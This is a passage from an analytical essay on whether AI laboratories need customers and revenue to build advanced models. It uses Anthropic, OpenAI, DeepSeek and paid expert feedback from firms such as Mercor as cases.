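OpenAI and Anthropic are poor examples of labs doing without applications, because customers cover nearly all of Anthropic's costs and a large part of OpenAI's. Without those sales, the companies might not have had the chips to run their unreleased models. An unreleased model also usually follows earlier released ones, and its developers may have used what they learned from customers of those models to train it.

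The influence of research is especially hard to separate from that of products in coding, which is both the main tool of AI research and one of the main things these companies sell. When a programmer at a bank corrects Claude, the correction can help Anthropic build a model that is better at running the company's experiments. An improvement made for Anthropic's researchers can also make the model more attractive to the bank. Outsiders who see only the finished model cannot tell which kind of use led to an improvement.

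A laboratory could test whether the variety of customers' sessions improves a model by training two copies, one on its engineers' sessions and the other on an equal number of customers' sessions, then comparing them on research tasks and on unrelated work. If the copies did equally well, customers would matter only for the amount of data and money they provide. If the copy trained on customers' sessions did better on unrelated work, the variety of those sessions would have been valuable in itself.

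DeepSeek is a somewhat better example, because customers paid for so little of its work up to 2025. It also gives up both revenue and feedback by publishing its models' weights, since many developers run the models on their own machines, where DeepSeek can't see how they are used. Even so, its engineers learned to build models in a field where other companies' products had already shown what people wanted.

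### Buying feedback

A laboratory can also pay for the judgements that customers would have supplied. A tax accountant might write a difficult case, a correct answer and a list of points a good answer must include. Contractors can build a training environment, such as a copy of an accounting program with invented invoices and a check that the books balance at the end.

Supplying expert work and training environments for AI models has become a large business. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day. At an assumed $100 an hour, that buys 15,000 hours of expert work a day, shared among Mercor's clients. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Actual spending in 2026 may have differed,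 but $1 billion would be about a ninth of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year.

On these figures, a laboratory that can afford frontier computing can also afford to buy a lot of feedback. DeepSeek had difficulty at an earlier stage, when it could train strong models but could not pay enough experts to label data. Its researchers did the labelling themselves, which left them less time to test new ideas.

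DeepSeek's shortage also suggests that its ordinary users didn't provide the expert judgements it needed. By May 2026, it had a popular chatbot and business customers, but Liang still had half of his core researchers labelling data. The users may have asked mostly easy questions, or lacked the expertise to judge the answers to hard ones, as people usually do when they ask how to treat an illness.

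A laboratory that buys feedback has to know what to ask for. If it never thinks of tenancy disputes, it will not hire a housing lawyer. Customers bring such problems unprompted, so a product may be most useful for deciding which experts to hire. A laboratory could get some of this guidance from surveys of people's work or public collections of chatbot requests, but neither will show uses that only a better model would make possible.

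### What these laboratories show about the three claims

DeepSeek's work weakens the technical claim but doesn't refute it. Its researchers redesigned a central part of the language model and trained R1 while the company had little revenue and few business customers. But nobody regards its models as AGI, and it has fallen behind the leaders on broad private tests. These shortfalls aren't strong evidence for the claim, because DeepSeek lacked chips and expert data as well as customers. Safe Superintelligence would provide a cleaner test if it showed a model.

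DeepSeek's history does not fit the strict financial claim. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for its rise, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors then put in about 150 billion yuan over two rounds while revenue remained small compared with infrastructure spending. The looser claim, that AGI requires at least the prospect of sales, fits better. High-Flyer's money was no longer enough once computing costs rose, and DeepSeek then raised its prices, hired a finance chief and prepared to go public. Investors may be paying for the chance of AGI, but Liang reportedly said that the company may later have to live on what it earns from business customers.

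These cases support the weak claim mainly because revenue can fund research. With more revenue before 2026, DeepSeek could have hired annotators so that its researchers could return to research. It is less clear that more users would have helped in other ways, since its existing users did little to reduce the need for labelling. Sutskever is betting that a product would slow his company down by taking chips and staff from research. Thinking Machines Lab chose to launch a product, and both companies' records are too short to show which choice leads to faster progress.
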